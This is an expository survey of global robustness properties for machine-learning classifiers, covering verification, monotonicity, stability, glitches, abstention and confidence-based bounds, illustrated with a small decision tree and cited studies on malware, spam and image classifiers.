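# Global robustness properties of classifiers and the cost of ignoring the data distribution

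## Classifiers, robustness at a single input, and what verification proves

A classifier is a function that assigns one of several labels to each input, such as "malware" or "benign" to a computer program. Small changes to an input can change its label, so an attacker may be able to disguise malware with a few edits. Researchers therefore try to prove that a classifier's label stays the same under such changes. Most of these proofs cover one input at a time. A global property is a stronger requirement because it must hold for every possible input, or every pair of possible inputs, including those no one has ever encountered.

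Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Robustness* that the global properties proposed by Chen and co-authors ignore how likely each input is. They accept that ignoring likelihood is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false guarantee, but they consider it too conservative for machine learning because it rejects classifiers that would behave acceptably in use. The dispute arises because a proof of robustness at a single input does not cover other inputs.

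### Inputs, labels and scores

A classifier takes as input a list of numbers called features, such as the size of a file or the brightness of a pixel. The feature space is the set of all lists the classifier accepts. With d features, an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) is a point in a d-dimensional space. Calzavara and colleagues assume that an unknown target function fixes the correct label of every point. A learning algorithm is designed to approximate that function from a training set, a collection of points with known labels.

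Many classifiers, including most neural networks, compute one score per class and predict the class with the highest score. The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. A positive margin means that the prediction is correct. Two inputs with margins near zero can have almost the same scores but different predicted labels, so a requirement on scores differs from a requirement on labels.

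Developers test a classifier on a test set of labelled inputs held out from training. Its accuracy is the share of those inputs that it labels correctly. Accuracy predicts performance in use only if the test inputs and the inputs it receives in use come from the same probability distribution, called the data distribution.

Formal verification usually makes a different assumption, that every point in the feature space is a possible input. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) distinguishes this case from two others, in which the possible inputs are only the points that satisfy explicit constraints (for example, nobody has worked for more years than they have lived) or only the points that follow some distribution. Tools based on automated reasoning assume the first case, so they treat an absurd combination of feature values exactly like a common one.

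### Permitted changes

Any claim about robustness needs a set A(x) of permitted changes: all the inputs that an attacker, or ordinary noise, could turn x into. Usually A(x) contains everything within some distance of x. Four distances are common:

- l∞ is the largest change to any single feature.
- l₁ is the sum of the changes to all features.
- l₂ is ordinary straight-line distance.
- l₀ is the number of features that change, however large the changes are.

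On images, an l∞ bound of 2/255 lets all colour values change simultaneously, each by up to two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

Calzavara and colleagues use a scheme that covers several of these. Each feature has a cost and an interval of allowed shifts. The attacker has a budget and may shift any group of features whose total cost fits within it, each by any amount in its interval. If every feature costs 1, intervals of [−δ, δ] and a budget equal to the number of features give the l∞ bound, while unlimited intervals and a budget of k give an l₀ bound of k features. An interval of [0, 0] means the attacker cannot change that feature.

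### Stability, robustness and the test-set measure

A classifier g is stable at x if g(z) = g(x) for every z in A(x). The label need not be correct, so a useless classifier that gives every input the same label is stable everywhere. Calzavara and colleagues therefore call a classifier robust at x only if it is both stable and correct there. Izza and Marques-Silva instead define local robustness as stability alone. In their terms, an adversarial example is an input within the permitted distance of x that gets a different label from x.

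The standard measure of robustness is the share of test inputs at which the classifier is correct and stable. This share cannot exceed accuracy and can be far lower. Calzavara and colleagues trained a single decision tree of depth 5 on Cod-RNA, one of their three public datasets. It labelled 87.4% of the test inputs correctly but was robust at only 43.3% of them when an attacker could shift one feature by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tree of the same depth trained with TREANT, a learning algorithm that accounts for such attacks, was less accurate, at 81.0%, but was robust at 70.3% of the test inputs.

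### What a verifier proves

Where features are real numbers, A(x) usually contains infinitely many inputs. A test runs the classifier on only one of them, so testing cannot cover the whole set. A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, a region of inputs and a required property, and tries to determine whether the property holds for every input in the region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that verifiers in practice check whether the region contains an input that violates the property. Showing that no such input exists proves the property. If the verifier finds one, it returns it as a counterexample.

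For stability at x, the region is A(x) and the property is "the label equals g(x)". For robustness in the stricter sense, the property is a positive margin for the correct class throughout A(x).

A counterexample is quicker to check than a claimed proof, because anyone can run the classifier on it and look at the label. The rules of the annual competition for neural network verifiers reflect this difference, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A tool gets 10 points for correctly reporting either a proof or a violation, gets none for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

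A verifier is sound if it never declares that a property holds when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. The two are independent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compare methods of computing bounds using a small calculation that shows how a sound method can be incomplete. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. A network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and then z = y₁ + y₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so z = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

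Interval bound propagation, the verification method that needs the least computation, does not account for the cancellation. It computes that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, treats them as independent, and derives an upper bound of 4 on z. This bound is correct but loose. For example, z never exceeds 3, but a bound of 4 cannot prove this, so the method must return "unknown".

Branch and bound is the usual way to make such a method complete. In this example, it splits the range of x₂ into two halves, from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1, and repeats the interval arithmetic on each. This shows that z is at most 3 in both halves, which proves the property. A complete verifier keeps splitting until it has a proof or a counterexample. The competition tool PyRAT is complete in this sense for networks built from ReLU units (units that replace negative values with zero), according to its developers'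 entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The condition "given enough time" matters in practice because robustness verification for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the number of splits grows exponentially in the worst case. Ladner and colleagues report results for two image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, was run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images, with an l∞ bound of 2/255. Of the images, the smaller network labelled 83.54% correctly, and the verifier proved robustness at 66.04% and ran out of time on 6.58%. For the wider network, the figures were 85.37%, 60.28% and 14.33%.

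The proved share, or certified accuracy, is therefore only a lower bound on robustness. Adding the timeouts gives an upper bound, so the true figure is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the smaller network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. The wider network may still be more robust, despite its lower certified accuracy.

### A failed search is not a proof

Before attempting a proof, many verifiers run an attack, which searches for a counterexample by repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that shrinks the margin. A counterexample disproves robustness at the original input, but one may still exist if the attack fails to find it.

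For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify inputs chosen in advance and to classify nearby inputs correctly. They then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that every attack missed. In the two networks where they measured the distance, these counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest correctly classified input, while the search regions extended 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction. An attack that samples such a region is very unlikely to land in so thin a misclassified area.

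Some tools report that a property holds when they have only failed to find a violation. SobolBox, another competition entrant, does this after sampling a network's outputs and searching for their extremes. The true range of outputs may be wider than the range it finds, and its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

Even when a verification method is sound, the program that implements it can have errors. Zhou and colleagues ran established verifiers on their networks and found false proofs from three of them. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each in one of the two modes tested, "proved" robustness at all nine inputs that had a planted counterexample nearby. The error came from a software library that both verifiers used, which made a wrong assumption about one type of layer. The library's developers have since corrected it. A verifier's proof is therefore only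 as reliable as its method and its code, but it is still a different kind of evidence from a search that found no counterexample.

### A tree small enough to check by hand

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate their work with a tree on two features. The root tests whether x₁ is at most 10. If it is, the left branch tests whether x₂ is at most 5. Otherwise, the right branch tests whether x₂ is at most 8. They number all seven nodes, so the four leaves are 3, 4, 6 and 7.

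| Leaf | x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | at most 10 | at most 5 | +1 |
| 4 | at most 10 | above 5 | −1 |
| 6 | above 10 | at most 8 | +1 |
| 7 | above 10 | above 8 | −1 |

The attacker can change either feature, but not both, by at most 1. Only a change that crosses a threshold can alter the label, so a complete check takes a few lines.

The input (12, 7) falls in leaf 6 and gets the label +1. If the attacker changes x₁, its new value is between 11 and 13. That is always above 10, and x₂ is still 7, so the label stays +1. If the attacker changes x₂, its new value is between 6 and 8. Every value in that range, including 8, passes the right branch's test of "at most 8", so the label again stays +1. These are the only permitted changes, so the tree is stable at (12, 7). If +1 is also the correct label, the tree is robust at that input.

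The input (8, 6) falls in leaf 4 and gets the label −1. Changing x₁ can raise it to at most 9, which has no effect. Changing x₂ from 6 to 5 moves the input into leaf 3, which has the label +1. So the tree is unstable at (8, 6), and (8, 5) is the counterexample.

Whether the tree is stable at (9.5, 8.5) depends on which changes are permitted. The label there is −1. If the attacker may change only one feature, by up to 1, the label stays the same, because raising x₁ past 10 leads to leaf 7, which is also −1, and lowering x₂ by 1 leaves it well above 5. If both features may move by up to 1 at once, the tree is unstable, because the attacker can reach (10.5, 8), which is in leaf 6 and gets +1.

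### The input next door

The one-feature rule is stable at (12, 7) but not at (12, 7.1). Both inputs are in the same leaf and have the same label, but from (12, 7.1) the attacker can raise x₂ to 8.1, which crosses the threshold and changes the label to −1.

The proof at (12, 7) guarantees that (12, 7.1) is labelled +1, because that point is one of the permitted changes to (12, 7). It gives no guarantee about what happens when somebody starts from (12, 7.1) and changes that. Yet a classifier in use receives inputs like (12, 7.1), because new inputs are drawn from the data distribution and almost never repeat the test set exactly. This is Calzavara and colleagues' main complaint about the standard measure: if the sampling had produced (12, 7.1) instead of (12, 7), a success would have become a failure, and two similar test sets can give noticeably different robustness figures for the same classifier.

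A larger test set makes the estimated share more reliable, but each proof still concerns a single starting point. To guarantee stability at inputs nobody has sampled, a property has to quantify over the starting points as well as the changes.

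## Properties that quantify over every input

In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) write global properties as logical formulas of the form ∀x. φ(x) or ∀x, x′. φ(x, x′), where ∀ means "for all" and φ is the condition that must hold.

### How many inputs a property compares

Chen and colleagues work with properties that have two parts. A condition μ picks out which inputs to compare, and a requirement ν restricts their scores. Writing s(x) for the score of x, the general form is:

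for all x, x′, …: if μ(x, x′, …), then ν(s(x), s(x′), …)

Some properties concern one input at a time. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted class, to be at least κ at every input. Any input with lower confidence is a counterexample, and confirming it takes one run of the network.

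Most properties that matter for security, and many fairness requirements, compare a classifier's outputs on two inputs. For example, a fairness requirement might be that two people who differ only in gender must get the same label. A counterexample to such a property is a pair of inputs, so confirming it takes two runs of the classifier. Computer scientists call a statement that relates several runs of the same program a hyperproperty.

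*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) defines global specifications over any number of inputs and allows the requirement to depend on the inputs as well as the outputs. Lipschitz continuity needs both, because it requires the scores of any two inputs to differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs.

### Why a pair is harder to check

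When a verifier checks stability at one input, that input's label is given, and the verifier only has to search nearby for a different label. Boetius and Leue point out that a global property offers no such reference point. Suppose a verifier looking for close inputs with different labels tries (8, 6) in the example tree and gets −1. That result doesn't show a violation until the verifier also finds (8, 5), which gets +1. The verifier has to find both inputs, and the pair could be anywhere in the feature space.

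The usual solution is self-composition, which means running two copies of the classifier side by side and treating them as one larger program. Boetius and Leue show how this turns a question about pairs into one that an ordinary neural network verifier can handle. To compare all pairs within an l∞ distance δ, they proceed as follows:

1. The verifier considers every input x in the feature space together with every list of shifts τ, one shift per feature, each between −δ and δ.
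2. A small hand-built network turns x and τ into the pair x and x + τ, moving the second input back to the edge of the feature space if it falls outside.
3. Each copy of the classifier computes the scores for one member of the pair.
4. Another hand-built network subtracts the largest difference between corresponding scores from the permitted difference.

If the final number is never negative, the property holds for all pairs. Each pair is now a single input, but that input has twice as many coordinates as before, and the check must cover the whole feature space instead of a small box around one point.

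A second difficulty is that a verifier's bounds can fail to reflect how close the two inputs are. For example, if a classifier's score is its one feature, x, which ranges from −1 to 1, then the scores of two inputs at most 0.1 apart also differ by at most 0.1. A verifier that bounds each copy separately finds only that both scores lie between −1 and 1, so it cannot rule out a difference of 2. The same weakness made interval bound propagation too loose in the earlier calculation. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) therefore describes a method that links corresponding parts of the two copies.

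For tree ensembles, which add up the scores of many decision trees, Chen and colleagues use a yes-or-no variable for each threshold test and then double all the variables to represent the second input. With n independent tests, one input has up to 2ⁿ combinations of answers, and a pair has up to 2²ⁿ, the square of that. In *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) search for the two inputs that satisfy a given constraint and have the largest possible difference in score. An insurer could check whether one attribute has too much influence on a client's health score by requiring the two clients to differ only in that attribute. The largest difference is then the most that changing the attribute can change any client's score. This search is NP-complete, so their program reports upper and lower bounds that tighten as it runs, in case it cannot finish.

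### Why the distribution of security data matters

Chen and colleagues accept that the share of test inputs at which a classifier is stable is useful if later inputs follow the same distribution, but they argue that in security they often don't. Malware changes over time, so a detector soon receives programs unlike those in its test set. An attacker may also search for an unusual program at which the classifier is unstable and start from there. A property that holds for all inputs still holds in both cases.

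Only the property carries over, not the accuracy. A classifier that gives every input the same score is useless, yet it satisfies all five properties below, just as it satisfies stability at an input. Chen and colleagues therefore train for accuracy and impose the properties as constraints.

Chen and colleagues consider the usual distance-based definition of robustness a poor fit for security. It suits images, where an attacker can alter every pixel slightly. A spammer, by contrast, can rewrite a profile description completely but cannot easily acquire 50,000 followers. They call a feature low-cost if an attacker can change it to any value with little time, effort or money, and high-cost otherwise.

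The three datasets cover Twitter spam accounts, spam links on Twitter, and cryptojacking, in which a web page uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. A score of at least 0 means "malicious" and a lower score means "benign". The logistic function converts the score s(x) into a probability p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x))), so a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%.

### Monotonicity

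Monotonicity concerns one feature j and requires that raising it never lowers the score:

for all x, x′: if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other features are equal, then s(x) ≤ s(x′)

The attacker adds harmless-looking material to something malicious, for example by inserting ordinary content into an infected PDF. If the classifier's score is monotonically increasing in the features that count this material, adding more cannot make the file look less suspicious. The attacker then has to remove something, which may be harder or break the attack.

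For some features the direction is reversed. Chen and colleagues require the spam score to fall, or stay the same, as an account gains followers, because followers are expensive. In 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts that they collected from an underground forum, prices rose with the number of followers. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those advertised with longer names. The score must therefore rise, or stay the same, with the length of the name, so that an attacker can lower it by changing the name only by paying for a shorter one.

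One counterexample is a pair of web pages scored by a simplified cryptojacking detector. Both pages use WebAssembly, a technology for running fast code in a browser, but one uses a single web worker (a background process) and the other uses three. Extra workers should make a page more suspicious, yet the detector gives the page with three a lower score.

The tree from the previous section is small enough to test completely. Treat its labels, +1 and −1, as scores. To test x₁, compare each leaf on the left of the threshold at 10 with each leaf on the right that covers some of the same values of x₂:

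| Range of x₂ | Score when x₁ is at most 10 | Score when x₁ is above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| at most 5 | +1 | +1 |
| above 5, at most 8 | −1 | +1 |
| above 8 | −1 | −1 |

The score never falls from left to right, so the tree is monotonically increasing in x₁. These three comparisons cover infinitely many pairs of inputs. The tree is monotonically decreasing in x₂, because raising x₂ can only change the score from +1 to −1. It is not monotonically increasing in x₂, since (12, 7) scores +1 and (12, 9) scores −1.

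The tree satisfies a global property in each of its features but is still unstable at (8, 6). Chen and colleagues describe global robustness as strictly stronger than local robustness. That is true when both refer to the same condition φ, but a global guarantee of one kind need not imply a local guarantee of another. For example, monotonicity restricts the direction in which a score moves but not how far it moves.

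### Stability under changes to chosen features

The property that Chen and colleagues call stability does limit the distance. For a single feature j and a constant c, it requires:

for all x, x′: if all features except j are equal, then |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ c

The attacker can replace feature j with any value, so the size of the change does not matter. For a set F of such features, the score may change by at most c times the number of features that differ, so changing two features may move it by up to 2c.

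This property, called feature-subset stability, limits how much the score can change, but the label can still change. For example, if c is 1 and an account scores 0.4, a permitted change can lower the score to −0.6 and change the label from "malicious" to "benign". A classifier can also violate the property without any change of label.

Chen and colleagues illustrate a violation with an account with 2,000 followers. They require that changing the proportion of links in its tweets alter the score by at most 1. Lowering the proportion from 0.9 to 0.223 changes the score by 1.31, so these two versions of the account are a counterexample.

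One such pair refutes the property but does not show how common violations are. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into regions and counts those where a small change to chosen features can cause a misclassification.

### High confidence

Low-cost features often help a classifier when nobody is trying to evade it, so removing them would waste information. The high-confidence property lets them decide borderline cases only. For a set F of low-cost features and a threshold δ, it requires:

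for all x, x′: if all features outside F are equal and p(x) ≥ δ, then s(x′) ≥ 0

If the classifier assigns an input a probability of at least δ of being malicious, it must still classify that input as malicious however the attacker changes the features in F. In cryptojacking detection, the feature that an attacker can easily change records whether a page uses a hash function (a routine that mining software runs repeatedly) from a known list. An attacker can avoid detection by renaming the function. A counterexample would be a page that the classifier labels malicious with 98% probability, but benign after the attacker renames the function.

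The property protects in only one direction. It allows the classifier to label a benign page "malicious" after a low-cost change, because that is not an evasion.

Chen and colleagues set δ to 0.98, which requires the score of x to be at least 3.89. If no permitted change can lower any score by more than 3.89, the score of every confident detection stays at 0 or above. They call this condition maximum score decrease and prove that it implies high confidence. The condition is stricter than necessary because it also restricts low-confidence inputs.

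Whether stability is enough depends on the size of the stability constant. In the cryptojacking task the constant is 0.1, so changing the one low-cost feature cannot undo a confident detection. The two Twitter tasks use a constant of 8, which would allow a score to fall from 5 to −3.

The formula lets the attacker change all the features in F at once. For the Twitter tasks, Chen and colleagues check a weaker version in which the attacker may change any low-cost feature, but only one.

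### Redundancy

Redundancy deals with attackers who change several low-cost features. It divides these features into M groups, and a confident detection may fail only if the attacker changes at least one feature in every group:

for all x, x′: if all features outside the groups are equal, p(x) ≥ δ, and at least one group is entirely unchanged, then s(x′) ≥ 0

Chen and colleagues arrange the eight low-cost features of a Twitter account into four groups of two, which describe the profile, the number of tweets, the links in them and the mentions of other users. They require redundancy between any two groups, which means that a confidently detected account must not become "benign" when the spammer changes only one group. For example, a spammer must not escape detection by changing just the total and daily number of tweets, but may escape by also changing the links.

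Chen and colleagues describe redundancy as strictly stronger than high confidence. This is correct for the version of high confidence that allows only one feature to change, because redundancy also covers simultaneous changes within a group. It is not correct for the high-confidence formula applied to all the groups together, because that formula forbids evasion even when the attacker changes every group, while redundancy permits evasion in that case.

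### Small neighbourhood

The last of the five properties is closest to the usual idea of robustness, because the attacker may change every feature at once, but only slightly. Security features have very different scales: an account might have thousands of followers and a link ratio below 1. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the change in each feature by σᵢ, the standard deviation of that feature, and define the distance d(x, x′) as the largest result. The property is:

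for all x, x′: if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ c·ε

For Twitter accounts, ε is 0.1 and c is 50, so each feature may move by a tenth of its standard deviation and the score by at most 5. A counterexample is a pair of nearly identical accounts whose scores differ by more than 5. For spam links, the limit on the change in score is 15, which is very loose, since a score of 15 corresponds to a probability above 99.9999%. How much protection the property gives depends heavily on these constants.

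Suppose both features in the example tree have a standard deviation of 1, and let ε be 0.1 and c be 10, so that scores may differ by at most 1. The inputs (12, 8) and (12, 8.1) are close enough to compare, but the score jumps from +1 to −1 between them, a difference of 2, so the tree fails.

Raising c to 20 increases the limit to 2, and the tree passes. But no two of its scores differ by more than 2, so the property no longer rules anything out. Every choice of constants leads to one of these two outcomes. A sum of many trees can avoid both, because crossing one threshold may change the total only a little.

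### Glitches

Both robustness and monotonicity can flag behaviour that nobody would call a mistake. If a university admits everyone above a certain grade, two applicants with almost equal grades can get different decisions. Many real relationships also rise over one range and fall over another. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for a more suspicious pattern, in which the output moves one way and then back over a small change in the input. For example, a model might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65.

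Their definition compares three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, which differ only in feature i and are in increasing order. They form a glitch of size α if two conditions hold:

- The score at x is either higher than both outer scores or lower than both.
- The smaller of the two differences in score, divided by the distance between x⁻ and x⁺, is at least α.

If acceptance is 1 and rejection is 0, both output differences in the admissions example are 1 and the outer grades are 0.1 apart, so the glitch has a magnitude of 10. Chandra and colleagues define the glitch itself, so the corresponding global property is that no glitch of magnitude α exists.

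A classifier that is monotone in a feature has no glitches in that feature, because its score never reverses direction. The example tree therefore has none. Lipschitz continuity limits the magnitude of glitches but does not exclude them. The middle input is within half the total distance of at least one outer input, so with Lipschitz constant L, the smaller difference in score is at most L/2 times the total distance, and the magnitude is at most L/2. A function without glitches need not be Lipschitz continuous. For example, eˣ has no glitches because it always rises, but it has no Lipschitz constant because its slope increases without limit.

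Chandra and colleagues compared glitches with ordinary robustness violations on several existing models. On one, they searched around 2,200 test inputs and found 258 robustness violations but only 34 glitches. Of the violations, 35 were near training examples with different labels, where a change of label was expected. On another model, they found 392 violations, 389 of them near such examples, and 23 glitches. Glitches were rarer than violations on both models, but the counts don't show what share of glitches are errors.

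A breast cancer model provides better evidence that a glitch can be an error. Its predicted likelihood of cancer dropped sharply and then rose again as a measure of deformity in the cell boundaries increased. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

Searching the whole input space for glitches requires three copies of the variables that describe the model, one for each input. Deciding whether a tree ensemble has a glitch of a given size is NP-complete, even if no tree is deeper than four levels. In practice, Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined, including ensembles with hundreds of features.

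### The properties compared

In the table, F is a set of low-cost features, and a confident detection is a "malicious" label with probability at least δ.

| Property | Inputs compared | What stays fixed | What must not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum confidence | 1 | Nothing | Confidence must not fall below κ at any input |
| Monotonicity | 2 | Every feature except one | The score must not fall as that feature rises (or must not rise, in the decreasing version) |
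| Feature-subset stability | 2 | Every feature outside F | The score, by more than c for each feature that differs |
| High confidence | 2 | Every feature outside F | The label of a confident detection |
| Redundancy | 2 | Every feature outside the groups, and at least one whole group | The label of a confident detection |
| Small neighbourhood | 2 | No feature exactly, but each moves by at most ε standard deviations | The score, by more than c·ε |
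| Absence of glitches | 3 | Every feature except one | The score must not move one way and back with a magnitude of α or more |

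## Why the simplest form of global robustness fails, and three repairs

The small-neighbourhood property limits how far scores may move between nearby inputs. A more direct requirement is that nearby inputs get the same label. With ‖x − x′‖ for the distance between two inputs, the simplest form of global robustness is:

for all x, x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then g(x) = g(x′)

The simplest form of global robustness requires that small changes to any input leave its label unchanged. On real-valued features, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can satisfy this requirement. Researchers have weakened it by letting the classifier abstain, applying the requirement only to confident predictions, or limiting the change in scores instead of labels.

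### The impossibility proof

Izza and Marques-Silva prove that every classifier with at least two labels on real-valued features violates this property, however small ε is. If input a gets label A and input b gets label B, we can place a row of points on the straight line from a to b, with neighbouring points at most ε apart. The row starts with label A and ends with label B, so two neighbours somewhere in it must have different labels, and they are a counterexample. The same argument works for a smaller ε with more points.

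In the example tree, (12, 7) gets +1 and (12, 9) gets −1. With ε = 0.5, the row has x₂ equal to 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9. The labels are +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1, so (12, 8) and (12, 8.5) violate the property.

The argument also works in spaces without straight lines, as long as the space is connected, meaning that it does not split into two separate pieces. If some inputs could not be reached from a in steps of at most ε, each of them would be more than ε away from every input that could. The reachable and unreachable inputs would then form two separate pieces, which is impossible in a connected space. So b can be reached from a in such steps.

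We get a stronger result by repeatedly halving the line, each time keeping a half whose ends have different labels. These halves shrink to a single point. Every neighbourhood of that point contains both labels, so the classifier is unstable there for every positive ε.

Izza and Marques-Silva's argument refutes a definition of certified robustness that they quote from earlier work, under which a guarantee must be available for any input, because no guarantee is possible at the point that the halving finds. But their conclusion that any claim to have proved a classifier robust is wrong, including the results of the annual verifier competition, is too broad. A proof of stability at one test image concerns only that image, so an unstable point elsewhere does not refute it.

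### Where the proof does not apply

The proof needs steps of length at most ε that stay inside the feature space, and with discrete features such steps may not exist. If all features are categorical and the distance is l₀, the number of changed features, then an ε below 1 permits no change and every classifier is trivially robust. At ε = 1, a and b can be connected by changing one feature at a time, so the impossibility result applies again. The same happens with rounded numbers once ε reaches the rounding step. Izza and Marques-Silva tested this on binarized neural networks, which use discretized features. They allowed only one feature to change and still found counterexamples in every experiment.

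The proof also fails if the feature space consists of pieces more than ε apart, because a classifier can then give each piece its own label. Athavale and colleagues discuss two earlier fairness verifiers that use this. They divide the inputs by their categorical features and compare only inputs in the same part. The continuous features still form a connected space within each part, so a network can pass only if it gives all inputs in a part the same label. This means no continuous feature can affect a decision.

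### A classifier with one feature

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the problem with five training inputs. The inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4 have the label 0, while 0.7 and 1 have the label 1. A standard machine learning library fits the score

s(x) = 0.93198992x − 0.64735516

and the classifier predicts 1 when the score is at least 0. The boundary is at about 0.69459459, so the classifier labels all five inputs correctly. The closest of them to the boundary is 0.7, at a distance of about 0.00540541. For any smaller ε, the classifier is stable at every training input, and its measured robustness is 100%.

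The global statement is still false for every positive ε. If ε is 0.005, the inputs 0.693 and 0.696 are within ε of each other but get different labels. If ε is one millionth, the same is true of 0.694594 and 0.694595.

Neither pair reveals a mistake. To fit the training data, the classifier must change its label somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and any choice of boundary produces such pairs. If inputs between 0.4 and 0.7 were impossible, the same classifier would satisfy the property for every ε below 0.3.

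### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the classifier decline to answer. They add a label ⊥, meaning "no prediction", and treat two labels as compatible if they are equal or if at least one of them is ⊥. A classifier F is globally robust in their sense if:

for all x, x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) and F(x′) are compatible

A row of points from label A to label B no longer leads to a contradiction, because points along it can be labeled ⊥. Regions with different ordinary labels must be more than ε apart, and the classifier abstains between them.

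To decide where to abstain, Leino and colleagues use a Lipschitz bound on differences between scores. Suppose class j has the highest score at x. For every other class i, let Kᵢⱼ be a number such that moving an input by a distance r changes the difference between the two scores by at most Kᵢⱼ·r. The rule follows in three steps:

1. Within distance r of x, the lead of class j over class i shrinks by at most Kᵢⱼ·r.
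2. If the lead at x exceeds Kᵢⱼ·r for every other class i, no class can overtake j within that distance, so the original classifier is stable there and F returns j.
3. If the lead over any class is too small, F returns ⊥.

A simpler version bounds the scores of i and j separately and adds the two bounds. It is also safe but may abstain more often, because it assumes that one score falls as fast as possible while the other rises as fast as possible.

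Setting r to ε/2 is enough for global robustness at distance ε. If two inputs at most ε apart got different ordinary labels, their midpoint would be within ε/2 of both, so the original classifier would have to give it both labels, which is impossible.

In the one-feature example, the score changes by 0.932 per unit of x. With ε = 0.1, the classifier abstains when the score is within 0.0466 of zero, which happens when x is between about 0.6446 and 0.7446. Every input labelled 0 is now more than 0.1 away from every input labelled 1. However, the classifier now returns ⊥ for the training input 0.7, which the original classifier labelled correctly.

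Any method that proves stability at single inputs could support this scheme, but most are too slow to run on each new input. A global Lipschitz bound covers the whole feature space, so the developer computes it only once. Leino and colleagues add ⊥ to the network as an extra class. To score ⊥, they take each competing class's score, add the most it could rise and the most the leading score could fall, and keep the highest total. The network abstains when ⊥ has the highest score, so checking an input takes hardly longer than classifying it.

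This approach may produce a bound that is far too large. Leino and colleagues calculate the bound by taking the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, then multiplying these factors together. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the bound is 10 × 10 = 100. A classifier using that bound would require a lead 100 times larger than necessary.

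Training can reduce this problem because ⊥ is never the correct answer for a training input, so ordinary training penalises the network whenever its bound is too large to support a correct prediction. Leino and colleagues also prove that a global bound need not be worse than local bounds, which are computed separately around each input. If local bounds can certify a finite set of inputs, another classifier exists that gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them all with one global bound. The proof constructs a classifier whose score grows steadily with distance from the boundary, but it does not show that training will find one.

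In their 2021 experiments on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the classifier was correct and certified robust to l₂ changes of up to 1.58 on 63% of test images. On the other 37%, it abstained or gave a wrong label.

A classifier that always returns ⊥ satisfies the definition for every ε, so a second measure is needed to show that a classifier is useful, such as the certified share of test images. That share depends on the data distribution, even though the guarantee does not. Leino and colleagues therefore hope that a well-trained network will abstain only on inputs unlike real data. Another option is to abstain outside a stable region computed in advance.

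### Requiring stability only for confident predictions

A classifier that always has to answer can still satisfy a weaker property that lets labels change near the boundary if the classifier is not confident there. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines confidence in a class as that class's score minus the highest score of any other class. A network is δ-globally robust for class c if no permitted change alters the label of any input for which the network's confidence in c is at least δ. The permitted changes can be small changes to every pixel's value, changes in brightness, a rotation, or a black square over part of the image.

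A larger δ makes the property easier to satisfy because the property then covers fewer inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore look for the smallest δ for which the property holds, which they call the minimal globally robust bound. In the one-feature example, if the score is the confidence in label 1 and an input can move by up to 0.1, the bound for label 1 is 0.0932. An input with that score is exactly 0.1 above the boundary, so no permitted change can take it below.

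The verifier VHAGaR approaches the bound from both sides. Each counterexample it finds shows that the bound is higher than the confidence at that input, while an optimisation program proves that no input above some higher confidence can change label. The true bound is between the two, and the interval narrows as the program runs. To speed this up, VHAGaR uses attacks to find confident counterexamples early and works out relations between the two copies of the network. For example, darkening an image can never raise the value of a pixel.

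In one experiment, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen looked for the level of network confidence above which blackening a 3 × 3 square at the centre of an image cannot change the label from 2 to 3. VHAGaR found the exact bound within the three-hour limit. Marabou, a general neural network verifier that they adapted for comparison, still had a gap of 86.6 between its lower and upper bounds. Across their experiments, on networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, the average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou.

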